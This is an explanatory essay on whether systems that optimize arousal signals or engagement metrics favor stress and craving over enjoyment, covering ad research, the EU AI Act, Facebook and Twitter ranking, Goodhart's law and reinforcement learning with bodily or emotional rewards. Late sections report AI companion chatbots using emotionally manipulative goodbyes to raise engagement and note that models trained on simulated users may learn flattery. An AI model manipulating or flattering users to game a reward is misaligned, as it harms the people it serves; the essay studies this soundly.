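Brain scans explained the most variation in elasticity beyond what surveys explained. The strongest single predictor was activity in the ventral striatum, one of the regions that responded to both wins and near misses in the gambling study by Clark and colleagues. The advertising study therefore supports using an expensive brain scanner more than it supports using a wristband. It covered only a few dozen commercials, too few to rank six methods with much confidence.

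Even a perfect prediction of sales would not measure enjoyment. A commercial can sell burglar alarms by frightening people, or cigarettes by making smokers crave them. Buying something is closer to wanting it than to liking it. The ventral striatum also responds to near misses, so its activity during a commercial does not necessarily mean that viewers are enjoying themselves.

Facial coding has done better at predicting whether people like an advertisement. In a 2015 study, Daniel McDuff and colleagues used webcams to record more than 12,000 responses by 1,223 people to 170 advertisements. They measured accuracy as the chance that their model would rank a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 50 percent. The model scored 85 percent for predicting which advertisements people liked and 78 percent for which made them more inclined to buy.

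Smiles helped to predict whether viewers liked an advertisement, but making people smile was not enough to increase their intention to buy. Advertisements were more likely to succeed if the brand appeared just before the most positive reaction. An advertiser might therefore sell more by moving only the logo, without making anyone happier. These results describe average responses to an advertisement. Most viewers' faces showed little expression most of the time, so one person's still face would be weak evidence of whether they liked it.

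### What European law requires

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, has specific rules for AI systems intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes data about the body and behavior as well as the face. The Act's introductory text gives happiness, excitement, satisfaction and amusement as examples of emotions. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so software that warns a pilot about tiredness is not emotion recognition under the Act.

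Since February 2, 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, a call center may not use webcams to track whether its staff are angry. The ban doesn't cover entertainment or advertising in general, but it might cover a game studio that used such a system to test a new game on its own employees. The Act also bans AI that uses manipulative techniques to distort people's behavior in ways that cause significant harm, which could apply to extreme emotional advertising.

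Where emotion recognition is allowed, the Act requires whoever uses the system to inform the people exposed to it, except in some criminal investigations. The Act set August 2, 2026, as the start date for this duty. The Union's data protection law also applies.

The Act also classes permitted emotion recognition systems as high-risk, which brings heavier duties, including risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. These duties were also originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. Whether they already apply to a company depends on how lawmakers acted on that proposal.

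Many of the games described here may fall outside the Act, which doesn't treat software as AI if it only follows rules written entirely by people. One such rule, in the game by Hossan and colleagues, slows the pillars when the player's pulse rises by more than five beats. Lopes and colleagues found that hand-written rules were by far the most common way for games to adapt. Such a game can change how stressed a player feels without counting as emotion recognition, while a webcam program that only labels smiles as happiness may count.

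## Emotion, sharing and engagement metrics

A company can learn what excites its users without a webcam or a wristband, by counting what they do. An *engagement metric* is a count of clicks, shares, replies or viewing time that a company uses to rank or improve a product. Social media companies use such counts to decide which posts appear at the top of each person's feed. If strong feelings make people more likely to press a button, a feed could optimize arousal although it has no sensor and nobody designed it to do so. The argument has three steps:

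1. People react more to posts that arouse them.
2. Ranking systems learn from these reactions which posts to show.
3. The systems therefore show people more arousing posts than they would otherwise see.

### Do arousing posts get more reactions?

The best-known evidence comes from *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (Berger and Milkman, 2011), which tracked 6,956 articles that appeared on the *New York Times* home page during three months of 2008. A fifth of them reached the newspaper's list of most e-mailed articles. Raters who did not know the hypothesis judged how much awe, anger, anxiety and sadness 2,566 of the articles evoked. An article one standard deviation above average in anger was 34 percent more likely to make the list, which would raise an average chance of 20 percent to about 27 percent. Awe raised the chance by 30 percent and anxiety by 21 percent, while sadness lowered it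 by 16 percent.

People shared articles that inspired awe almost as readily as articles that made them angry. A report that a rare treatment had cured a patient with AIDS scored high on awe, and a story about Wall Street bonuses scored high on anger. Positive articles were shared more overall than negative ones, so arousal explains the pattern better than outrage does. But practical usefulness increased sharing as much as awe did, and a useful article, such as a guide for voters, can be unexciting.

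Berger and Milkman then ran three small experiments, with 45 to 49 people in each, who rated their willingness to share a story from 1 to 7. In the first, a sausage company hired either a farmer or a rabbi to promote its pork, and willingness to share rose from 2.9 to 4.0 with the rabbi, the funnier version. In the second, an airline damaged a band's guitars, and willingness rose from 3.4 when the airline offered to help pay to 5.7 when it infuriated people more by refusing. In the third, a woman injured her hands, and willingness fell from 3.8 when she had fallen at her office to 2.4 in the sadder version, where she was hurt in the attacks of September 11, 2001. How energized people felt changed in the same direction each time, but they rated their own energy and only estimated whether they would share the story.

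A stronger claim is that bodily arousal itself makes people share. Berger (2011), in *Arousal increases social transmission of information*, proposed that activation of the autonomic nervous system mobilizes people to act, including by sharing. In an experiment with 40 students, those who had just jogged in place were more likely to e-mail a news article than those who had sat still. *Does Physiological Arousal Increase Social Transmission of Information?* reports no effect in two repeat experiments, with 111 and 160 students, who were asked about sharing on social media instead of by e-mail.

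These failures don't overturn the newspaper results, because an infuriating article gives people a reason to share it, which jogging doesn't. But they make it less likely that a fast pulse drives sharing. Angry readers may forward an article to warn a friend or blame a bank, and their racing hearts may not contribute to the decision.

The pattern also changes when people click instead of share. Upworthy, a website that specialized in viral news, tested different headlines for the same story on random groups of visitors. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analyzed 12,448 of these experiments. Each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, for example from 1.39 to 1.42 clicks per 100 views. The table compares the effects of a one-standard-deviation increase in particular emotions in the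 two studies.

| Emotion | Chance of making the most e-mailed list | Odds of a click on the headline |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | +34% | no reliable effect |
| Anxiety or fear | +21% | −0.7% |
| Sadness | −16% | +0.7% |
| Awe (e-mails) or joy (clicks) | +30% | −0.9% |

The effect sizes in the two columns aren't comparable, because reaching a list of top articles differs from getting one more click. But fear and sadness each have opposite effects in the two columns. Robertson and colleagues suggest that this is because people click in private but share in public, where they think about how they will look. A system that learned from clicks could therefore favor sadness over fear, while one that learned from shares could do the reverse. The researchers also warn that readers who click on negative headlines don't necessarily feel worse.

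Studies of Twitter provide some evidence that arousal is linked to sharing. In *Emotions and virality*, Pivecka, Ratzinger and Florack (2022) had 188 students judge which emotion each of 3,214 tweets by Austrian party leaders was meant to evoke. After adjustment for the politician and other factors, tweets meant to evoke high-arousal emotions got 17 percent more retweets than those meant to evoke low-arousal ones. Tweets meant to evoke unpleasant emotions got 12 percent fewer than those meant to evoke pleasant ones. Before adjustment, amusing tweets averaged 39 retweets, compared with 28 for sad tweets, 27 for angry ones and 24 for contented ones.

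However, arousal poorly predicted which tweets spread after four celebrity suicides. In *Online propagation of emotions*, Nouri, Saraf and colleagues (2025) found that tweets expressing disgust spread fast and kept spreading, angry ones spread fast but soon stopped, and fearful ones spread weakly, although all three emotions are unpleasant and fear is high in arousal. They classify joy as low in arousal, whereas Pivecka and colleagues classify it as high. Depending on the classification they choose, researchers could count the same joyful tweets as evidence for or against the arousal theory.

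Researchers disagree even more about valence. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* contradicts the *New York Times* finding. In *The Psychology of Virality*, Rathje and Van Bavel placed about two dozen key studies on Russell's map of valence and arousal. Most found that unpleasant, high-arousal posts spread the most, and a few found an advantage for positive or sad ones. None found that calm, pleasant content spread the most. Contentment, which arousal sensors miss, also seems to produce few shares.

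### What Facebook's formula rewarded

*Engagement-based ranking* puts the posts a person is most likely to react to at the top of their feed. Software predicts how likely the person is to respond to a post in each of several ways, multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. According to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

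Facebook's weights became public in 2021, when journalists reported on internal company documents. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, describe a point system from 2018 in which a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment 30. Leaving out the many other signals, a post's score for one person would be

score = P(like) + 5 × P(reaction) + 30 × P(comment)

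where P is the predicted probability. Suppose that a woman has a 20 percent chance of liking a friend's photograph of a cup of coffee, and a 1 percent chance each of adding an emoji and of commenting. The photograph scores 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.55. A post that insults her political party has only a 2 percent chance of getting her like, but a 5 percent chance of an angry emoji and a 3 percent chance of a comment. It scores 0.02 + 0.25 + 0.90 = 1.17 and appears above the coffee. (These probabilities are invented.)

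At first, "love," "haha," "wow," "sad" and "angry" all had the same weight. The formula therefore rewarded strong reactions whether they were pleasant or unpleasant, much as skin conductance rises with either kind of arousal. The resemblance is only partial, because "sad" had the same weight as "angry" even though sadness is usually low in arousal.

Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, report that Facebook cut the weight of the angry emoji from five likes to four in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020, then removed it from the formula that September. By then "love" and "sad" counted as two likes each. The company's data scientists had found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Other research found that people disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts.

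The angry emoji was also ambiguous. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, once told a user to click it to express dislike, but the formula counted the click in favor of showing that user more similar posts. After Facebook stopped counting the emoji, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence but were as active as before.

The libertarian magazine Reason (2021) objected that coverage of the angry emoji left out the loving one. People clicked "love" about 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times. At five points each, love would have earned 55 billion points and anger 2.1 billion. This is a good objection to the idea that Facebook's formula favored anger in particular, but a weaker one to the idea that it favored strong feelings, since love can be one. The totals also don't show which posts got the clicks, and a rare emoji can still strongly affect the ranking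 of the political posts that attract it.

Removing one emoji from the formula doesn't make a feed calm, either. In the example above, the insulting post still scores 0.92 without its angry reactions, because comments count heavily and people comment when they want to argue. Hagey and Horwitz describe a BuzzFeed article about things white people are supposedly guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or fighting about race.

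People who write posts also adjust them to get more engagement. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the 2018 change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80 percent. If other writers did the same, a feed could become angrier even if its software treated every emotion alike, because there would be more angry posts to choose from.

Zuckerberg had said the new system would improve users' well-being by encouraging contact with friends and family. People spent less time on Facebook, as he had predicted. The fall in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. But when the company surveyed users that summer, many felt their feeds had become worse.

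### What Twitter's ranking showed people

An angry feed may reflect the accounts a person follows rather than the ranking algorithm, so Milli and colleagues compared two feeds for the same people. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users let a browser extension collect the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for them, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and reported what emotions each tweet's author had expressed, what they felt themselves and whether they wanted to see similar tweets.

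The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the newest tweets, in standard deviations.

| What users reported | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger they felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If ratings followed bell curves, a difference of 0.27 in felt anger would mean that a random tweet from the algorithm's feed made its reader angrier than a random tweet from the other feed about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the feeds did not differ. The effect of one tweet is modest, but people see many tweets a day.

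Readers also felt more anxiety (0.12), more sadness (0.09) and more happiness (0.12). The researchers had expected happiness to rise and the unpleasant feelings to fall, reasoning that people return to a site that makes them feel good. The result fits an arousal explanation fairly well, since anger rose most, sadness rose least and a pleasant feeling rose too. It can't confirm that explanation, because the survey didn't measure how activated people felt, and a happy reader could have been thrilled or content.

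Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, but for political tweets they preferred the newest ones. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm's feed, so time spent would have been a poor guide to what users thought of the political tweets it showed them.

Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. This feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's, and more happiness. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Showing people what they say they want may make them feel better, but it may also reduce how much they hear from their political opponents.

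The audit captured one moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Rating tweets one by one also differs from scrolling past them. Longer experiments haven't always found lasting effects. Andrew Guess and colleagues changed how Facebook and Instagram ranked posts for up to three months in 2020 and found no significant change in political polarization. But they measured attitudes, and a feed could irritate someone every evening without changing their view of the other party.

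*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of ranking on people using their feeds normally. For ten days, the researchers reordered the feeds of 1,256 volunteers on X (formerly Twitter). They used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, then showed some people more of these posts and others fewer. Seeing more of them immediately increased negative emotions such as anger and sadness.

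The experiment is stronger evidence than the audit that a change in ranking can change how people feel. It is weaker evidence about arousal, because the researchers chose posts for their political content, and one of the feelings that increased was sadness. Hostile posts may simply have made people feel worse.

### Is engagement a measure of arousal?

None of these feed studies recorded users' heart rates or skin conductance, so calling engagement a proxy for arousal is an interpretation. People open an app out of habit while they wait for a bus, and they comment because a friend wrote the post. Friends who comment with condolences when someone's dog has died may feel sad and tender rather than excited. Facebook's point system still gave each significant comment 30 points. Curiosity can also keep a person reading for several minutes while a wristband would show them at rest.

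Engagement is a doubtful measure of enjoyment. Rathje and Van Bavel use the term *paradox of virality* for the finding that widely shared content is often not widely liked. In a survey of 511 Americans, people thought that divisive and negative posts were likely to spread but should not, and that accurate, positive and nuanced posts should. Some respondents may have given the answer they thought sounded respectable. But people may also be unable to look away from posts that upset them, much as near misses can make gamblers want to keep playing without pleasing them.

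Another explanation is that a few people do most of the sharing. Rathje and Van Bavel cite an estimate that about 0.1 percent of Twitter's users shared about 80 percent of the misinformation there. Suppose that 1,000 people see a hostile post, 20 are furious enough to share it and the other 980 feel little. A system that ranked posts by shares would put it above a post that delighted 500 people but moved only ten to share it. If all 1,000 had worn perfect arousal sensors, the delightful post could easily have had the higher average reading.

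## Would an optimizer favor craving or stress over enjoyment?

A feed that ranked posts by readers' arousal might have put the delightful post above the hostile one, but it might also have put a terrifying post above both. The argument that an optimizer of arousal would favor craving or stress over enjoyment has four premises:

1. The score rises with arousal and hardly at all with valence.
2. The optimizer can bring about states in which arousal is high but enjoyment is low.
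3. Those states score at least as high as enjoyable ones.
4. Nothing else in the system corrects the result.

If all four are true, the optimizer has no reason to favor enjoyment. It would favor craving or stress only if those states scored higher or cost less to produce. For example, a near miss costs a casino less than a win, so the optimizer would favor near misses if the two scored equally.

### Six experiences and one score

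Suppose that arousal runs from 0 to 1 and valence from −1 to 1, and that a wristband reports

signal = arousal + 0.1 × valence

The table applies this formula to six experiences, with invented numbers.

| Experience | Arousal | Valence | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull wait | 0.05 | −0.2 | 0.03 |
| Calm evening | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.27 |
| Loved song | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Haunted house | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.76 |
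| Near-miss gambling | 0.85 | −0.1 | 0.84 |
| Real fright | 0.95 | −0.8 | 0.87 |

If the company that makes the wristband tests it only on the first four experiences, the correlation between signal and valence is about 0.75, which suggests that the signal is a fair measure of happiness. But that correlation depends on the dull wait, which is low on both. Without the wait, the correlation among the remaining three is about −0.15. Over all six experiences, it is about −0.16.

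An optimizer that maximizes the signal picks the real fright, the least pleasant of the six experiences. If people must choose to return, few will come back for another fright, so the optimizer does better with near-miss gambling, which makes people want to play again whether or not they enjoy it. An optimizer that minimizes the signal, for example to lower a stress score, picks the dull wait. None of these optimizers picks the loved song or the calm evening, the two most pleasant.

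The example proves only that the four premises can be true together. Small changes to the numbers would give a different result. If the haunted house had an arousal of 0.8, its signal would be 0.86, and an optimizer that needed people to return would pick it over gambling.

### How Goodhart's law works

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described the problem in 1975. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as optimization causing the relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They describe four kinds. Regressional and extremal effects can arise just from picking whatever scores highest on the proxy. Causal effects arise when someone changes the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal, such as climbing stairs to raise a heart rate. Adversarial effects arise when other people exploit the proxy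 for their own goals, as when writers make their posts angrier to suit a feed.

In the regressional kind, the proxy is the goal plus noise:

proxy = goal + noise

The option with the highest score probably does well on the goal, but luck probably also raised its score a lot. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Its players will probably be better than average, but they won't be the best available. The first four experiences in the table show a similar loss. The haunted house has the highest signal, but its valence is 0.6, a little below the song's 0.8.

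A regressional effect alone would not make an arousal optimizer harmful. Suppose that arousal and valence have a correlation of 0.1, which is about what the daily-life data of Kuppens and colleagues imply, and that both follow bell curves. Then, in standard deviations from the average,

expected valence = 0.1 × arousal

The more arousing of two random experiences is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean in arousal, so its expected valence is 0.06 standard deviations above the mean. The most arousing of 1,000 is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean in arousal and 0.32 in valence. Under these assumptions, stronger optimization for arousal makes people slightly happier.

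The argument therefore needs an extremal effect, in which optimization pushes the score into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. One is that the model was too simple. In the haunted-house study, enjoyment peaked at a fear of about 6 out of 9. An equation with that peak is

enjoyment = 3 × fear − 0.25 × fear²

A designer who tried only mild scares, with fear from 0 to 3, would see enjoyment rise from 0 to 6.75. At a fear of 9, the equation gives 6.75 again, so terrified visitors would have no more fun than mildly frightened ones. A straight line through the points at 0 and 3 would instead predict an enjoyment of about 20.

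The other possibility is that the situation itself changes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the range it was designed for. For fear, the change might be the loss of safety. A pounding heart can accompany enjoyment when the man with the chainsaw is an actor, but is unlikely to when he is a real attacker.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes how large the errors have to be for optimizing a proxy to backfire. If the gap between proxy and goal follows a bell curve, optimizing the proxy becomes less useful but does not backfire. If very large gaps are common enough, and more common than very large values of the goal, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores. In the six-experience example, the correlation among the four highest signals is −0.93.

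Heart rate has a physical maximum, so its errors as a measure of happiness can't grow without limit. But they can be much larger than any effect of pleasure, as they are during exercise. A strong enough optimizer will find whichever experiences produce the highest readings, even if those are terror and exhaustion.

### Learning systems that use bodily signals as rewards

In *reinforcement learning*, a computer program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each result and learns to repeat the actions that lead to higher rewards. Researchers have used bodily signals in such rewards, though usually not for entertainment.

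McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, treated arousal as a warning. Four people each steered a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes while a sensor on one finger recorded their pulse. When someone is startled or anxious, less blood reaches the fingers and the pulse wave shrinks. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the size of the wave from what the driver could see. They then used its predictions to train a self-driving car in the same maze:

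reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse size

The task reward was for something like speed, and a larger predicted pulse meant a calmer driver. With λ at 0.25, the car learned faster than from the task reward alone and became cautious about collisions sooner. It also did better than a car that received a bonus for staying away from walls.

This is a real case of an optimizer choosing dull waiting. With λ near zero, the reward was almost entirely for calm, so the car avoided danger but had no reason to go anywhere, and it made only minimal movements.

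McDuff and Kapoor asked their drivers how stressful the task was. Two said "a lot" and two said "a little." The paper does not report a question about enjoyment. If one of the drivers had loved taking corners fast, the network would still have learned to treat fast corners as a threat.

#### A driver that sought arousal

*Play with Emotion* (Barthet, Khalifa and colleagues, 2022), the closest test of the argument, reversed the sign. It used a racing game whose players had rated their own arousal moment by moment. For each situation in the game, software estimated arousal from the five most similar moments in the players' data. The researchers then trained simulated drivers to maximize different things.

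| What the driver maximized | Average estimated arousal (0 to 1) | Game score (out of 16) | Time off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game score | 0.39 | 12.3 | 34% |
| Arousal | 0.62 | 3.0 | 60% |
| Similarity to skilled players' arousal | 0.50 | 11.0 | 32% |

The program that drove to maximize arousal swerved for no apparent reason, kept leaving the road and did not finish the first lap. Barthet and colleagues think it drove this way because players had rated their own mistakes as highly arousing, probably out of frustration. If so, the program had learned to make mistakes because players found them arousing.

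This result supports the premises that an optimizer can reach unpleasant arousal and that such states can outscore pleasant ones. Arousal was also high on the track's gravity-defying loop, which players presumably found thrilling, but the program did not confine itself to the loop. The support is limited because the players rated only arousal, so the researchers were guessing that players disliked their mistakes. The program's arousal scores were also estimates, made without anyone experiencing its driving.

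Rewarding similarity to skilled players' arousal worked much better, because too much excitement then reduced the reward as much as too little. But it required good examples. In the researchers' earlier experiments, which used weaker players' arousal, the simulated drivers were not competent.

*Closing the Affective Loop via Experience-Driven Reinforcement Learning Designers* (2024) comes closer to a commercial use. It describes a learning system that designs tracks for the same game and judges them with a model of players' arousal. A track designer that sought the highest arousal might build corners that make people crash. *PulseRide* (2025) describes a robotic wheelchair that avoids this problem by rewarding its controller most when the user's exertion stays in a moderate zone set for that person. When researchers told participants to go faster, the participants left the zone and the reward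 fell.

#### Brain signals that judge an action

Other researchers reward robots with *error-related potentials*, brief changes in brain activity that occur when someone sees a mistake. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. A program estimated the probability that an observer's brain had registered an error, and the arm received

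reward = 1 − probability of error

along with rewards for the task itself. By late in training, the arm succeeded in 39 percent of attempts. It succeeded in none when it received only a reward for finishing and a penalty for collisions, and in 54 percent with a detailed reward that engineers had designed by hand. The brain signals came from recordings of 12 people who had watched a different robot, so nobody was actually watching the arm.

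An error signal concerns an action rather than a mood, since a miserable person and a delighted one can both notice that a robot has dropped a can. The argument about craving and stress therefore doesn't directly apply to systems trained on error signals, but they still illustrate the danger of relying too much on one signal. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), a robot's success rate was 22 percent without brain signals, 37 percent with the signals weighted at 0.3, and 14 percent with them weighted at 0.5. Results varied so much between runs that the exact order is uncertain.

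Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, used a slower signal, blood flow in the front of the brain, which they measured while 25 people watched or controlled game characters and a robot. Their programs distinguished good from poor performance with an average F1 score of 0.67, and did better when calibrated to each person. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026) proposes using signs of mental effort and agreement as feedback for language models. A model rewarded for keeping a user's mental effort low might avoid difficult subjects that the user enjoys.

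#### Rewards for predicted emotion

Several recent systems reward emotion, mostly using estimates of how good or bad someone feels rather than how aroused they are. In *RLVER* (2025), a language model learns by talking to a simulated user, whose emotion score runs from 0 to 100 and changes after each reply. The reward is the final score divided by 100. *EmoLLM* (2026) includes a reward for improvement in a user's predicted emotional state from the start to the end of a conversation. *EIBench* (2026) rewards replies that make a simulated user less upset or more willing to engage.

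A reward for improvement creates an obvious temptation to upset people and then comfort them. *MICA* (2026) has a formula that removes most of it. The system represents a simulated user's unmet emotional needs as a point in space, where zero distance from the origin means that they are fully satisfied. Each reply earns

reward = distance before the reply − distance after it

If two replies reduce the distance from 5 to 4 and then to 3, their total reward is 1 + 1 = 2. If the first reply instead increases the distance from 5 to 7 and the second reduces it to 3, the total is the same, −2 + 4 = 2. A formula that ignored the −2 would give twice as much reward for hurting the user first.

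None of these rewards would favor frightening the user, because a frightened user would score badly. But the users in *RLVER*, *EIBench* and *MICA* are simulated, so a model may learn to say whatever pleases the simulation, such as flattery that would irritate a real person. A model can also earn the part of *EIBench*'s reward for willingness to engage by making the user want to engage without liking the conversation.

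Systems can respond to arousal without optimizing it. *Sympatheia* (2026) describes a voice assistant that adapts its replies to facial expressions, heart activity and skin conductance, and *Aura* (2026) describes a system that adapts to facial reactions, which it treats as noisy proxies. If such a system mistakes excitement for distress, the user gets an unneeded soothing reply, whereas training on a reward with the same error makes the system better at producing whatever causes the error.

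### Could the reward learn what people enjoy?

An engineer might object to the premise that the score hardly rises with valence, since a reward model doesn't have to rely on raw heart rate. It can combine many signals with information about what is happening, and people can teach it which moments they liked. McDuff and Kapoor mention a 2018 study by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who used people's facial expressions to train a program that draws sketches. Its sketches produced significantly more positive expressions in other people.

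Researchers have also used people's own judgments to train a reward based on brain activity. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, 2026) showed ten people computer-generated images and asked whether they were satisfied with each one. Their best program predicted the answers from electrical brain activity with 81 percent accuracy. In a second stage, when the program predicted that a person was dissatisfied, the software rewrote the instructions and generated another image, up to a fixed limit. For one image generator, average ratings rose from 3.67 to 4.16 out of 5.

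The brain signals may have contributed little to that gain. Zhang and colleagues compared the final images only with the first attempts, so rewriting the instructions without a sensor might have improved the images just as much. Satisfaction with a picture of seven ice cubes is also narrower than happiness. But the experiment shows that a reward based on bodily signals doesn't have to be an arousal score.

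The objection succeeds when the training labels come from people's own reports and the training data include the states the optimizer can reach. It fails when the labels come from tasks, because the model may learn to recognize talking or exercise instead of a feeling. It can also fail even when the model has passed a test. A model trained only on comedies might classify a scream as a laugh, and testing it on more comedies would not reveal the mistake, but an optimizer that can choose horror films could find it quickly.

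### Are the harmful states within reach?

Some optimizers can't produce stress or craving. One example is a music app that uses skin conductance to choose only among a listener's favorite songs. The sensor can't distinguish pleasant from unpleasant arousal, but the listener is already known to like the songs. Using the same sensor to pick the best of three familiar walking routes is also unlikely to cause harm.

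Another advantage of a weak optimizer is that it stays closer to typical outputs. According to *Embedded Agency*, typical outputs avoid extreme effects, but optimizing too hard leads away from them. A person comparing two playlists will probably stay among ordinary songs, whereas each of Barthet's simulated drivers had 500,000 rounds of exploration to find that leaving the road was exciting.

A weak optimizer does not give lasting protection, though. A program that makes one small change a day and keeps every improvement may eventually reach the same result that a powerful search would have found at once. The range of options can also grow while the score stays the same. For example, if the music app later adds sounds that software has composed to suit the listener's reactions, its designers can no longer rely on the old context.

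### Do people get used to it?

Repetition can undermine the premise that unpleasant states keep scoring highly, because bodily responses fade. Suppose that each real fright in the table produces 10 percent less signal than the one before:

first fright: 0.87

second fright: 0.87 × 0.9 ≈ 0.78

third fright: 0.87 × 0.9² ≈ 0.70

By the third exposure, the fright scores less than the haunted house's 0.76, but near-miss gambling, at 0.84, has been ahead since the second. Habituation helps only if responses to enjoyable experiences fade more slowly than responses to unpleasant ones. People get tired of songs too, and a player who sees a different near miss each time may lose interest slowly.

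Habituation can also push the optimizer toward new or more intense stimuli. In a horror game, once the same monster stops raising a player's pulse, the optimizer may switch to a louder one. So habituation works best as a safeguard when the optimizer has a small, fixed set of frights and plenty of varied pleasures. If the frights are varied and the pleasures are few, habituation may lead to escalation.

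### Won't people leave or complain?

People can usually take off a wristband, close an app or complain. If they do so whenever they stop enjoying themselves, they correct for a score that doesn't measure enjoyment. This is the best reason to doubt that a commercial product would maximize fright. But whether people leave depends on how much they want to continue as well as how much they enjoy it, so craving could keep them using a product they don't enjoy.

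A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that an experience produces the same signal each time, and that a person returns after each session with a fixed probability. Then

expected total signal = signal / (1 − chance of returning)

Suppose 10 percent of people return after a real fright, and 90 percent return after near-miss gambling or the loved song. (These rates are invented.) The expected totals are then 0.87 / 0.9 ≈ 0.97 for the fright, 0.84 / 0.1 = 8.4 for the gambling and 6.8 for the song. The song would have a higher total than the gambling if more than about 92 percent of people returned to it, while the calm evening would need about 97 percent. An optimizer that has to bring people back would therefore avoid the fright, but whether it favors craving or enjoyment depends on a small difference in return rates.

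People sometimes keep responding to something that annoys them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes an experiment in which chatbots answered users' goodbyes with emotionally manipulative messages, which raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Messages that hinted at something the user might miss kept people engaged by making them curious. Messages that seemed needy or controlling made people angry, and many of them stayed briefly to object. A system that measured success by the number of replies would count those objections as successes.

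This experiment measured engagement, not arousal, and sending a few extra messages doesn't amount to addiction. Some of the angry users may also have later left for good. Still, the result contradicts the idea that staying is a sign of enjoyment. People correct a system most reliably when the harm is immediate and they can go elsewhere, as with a horror game that makes them sick. They do so less reliably when the product acts on craving, when friends or work keep them there, or when the harm appears only weeks later.

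Even when users leaving has failed to correct the result, complaints can still work if someone at the company reads them and can change the score. Facebook's staff eventually stopped counting the angry emoji, so the premise that nothing corrects the result proved false there, but the change took years.

### Adding valence to the score

If a sensor could measure valence perfectly, a designer could repair the score in the six-experience example by giving valence more weight:

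score = arousal + *w* × valence

| Weight on valence (*w*) | Highest-scoring experience |
|---|---|
| Below 0.14 | Real fright |
| 0.14 to 0.21 | Near-miss gambling |
| 0.21 to 0.5 | Haunted house |
| Above 0.5 | Loved song |

A moderate weight is enough to rule out fright and gambling, but the calm evening never ranks first, and any weight on arousal counts against it. *EmoReward* (2026) describes a system for training video generators that lets designers reward valence alone, the average of valence and arousal, or closeness to a chosen target. The system measures the emotion in the video, not the viewer's. Applied to the six experiences, the average would give the song 0.70, the haunted house 0.65 and the calm evening 0.45, although the calm evening is more pleasant than the haunted house. The target option could favor calm, but only if someone had decided in advance that the person needed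 calm.

Another option is to prevent a high score on one measure from making up for a low score on another. *PERM* (2026) rewards supportive replies with the harmonic mean of three scores, including how positively the person is likely to receive the reply. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63, but their harmonic mean is

3 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.1) ≈ 0.25

Such a formula would stop a thrilling but horrible experience from scoring well. But if arousal were one of the scores, the formula would also lower the score of a lovely evening because it was quiet.

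Real valence sensors make mistakes, which matter more as the weight on valence increases. Suppose *w* is 1 and a smile-muscle sensor misreads a terrified grimace as a valence of 0.6. The real fright then scores 0.95 + 0.6 = 1.55, which beats the song's 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. Adding a valence measure helps only if its errors don't occur in the same states that the arousal score already favors. A designer can check this by testing the sensor on experiences that are unpleasant but arousing, which a product's ordinary users may rarely report.

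### Asking people

The more direct fix is to ask people how they feel and optimize for their answers. An app could avoid constant interruptions by asking only a random few percent of its users, since telling two experiences apart can take few answers. If answers about the same experience have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the valence scale, the average of 25 answers has a standard error of 0.5 / √25 = 0.1. The true valences of the loved song and near-miss gambling differ by 0.9, more than six times the standard error of the difference, so 25 answers about each would be enough.

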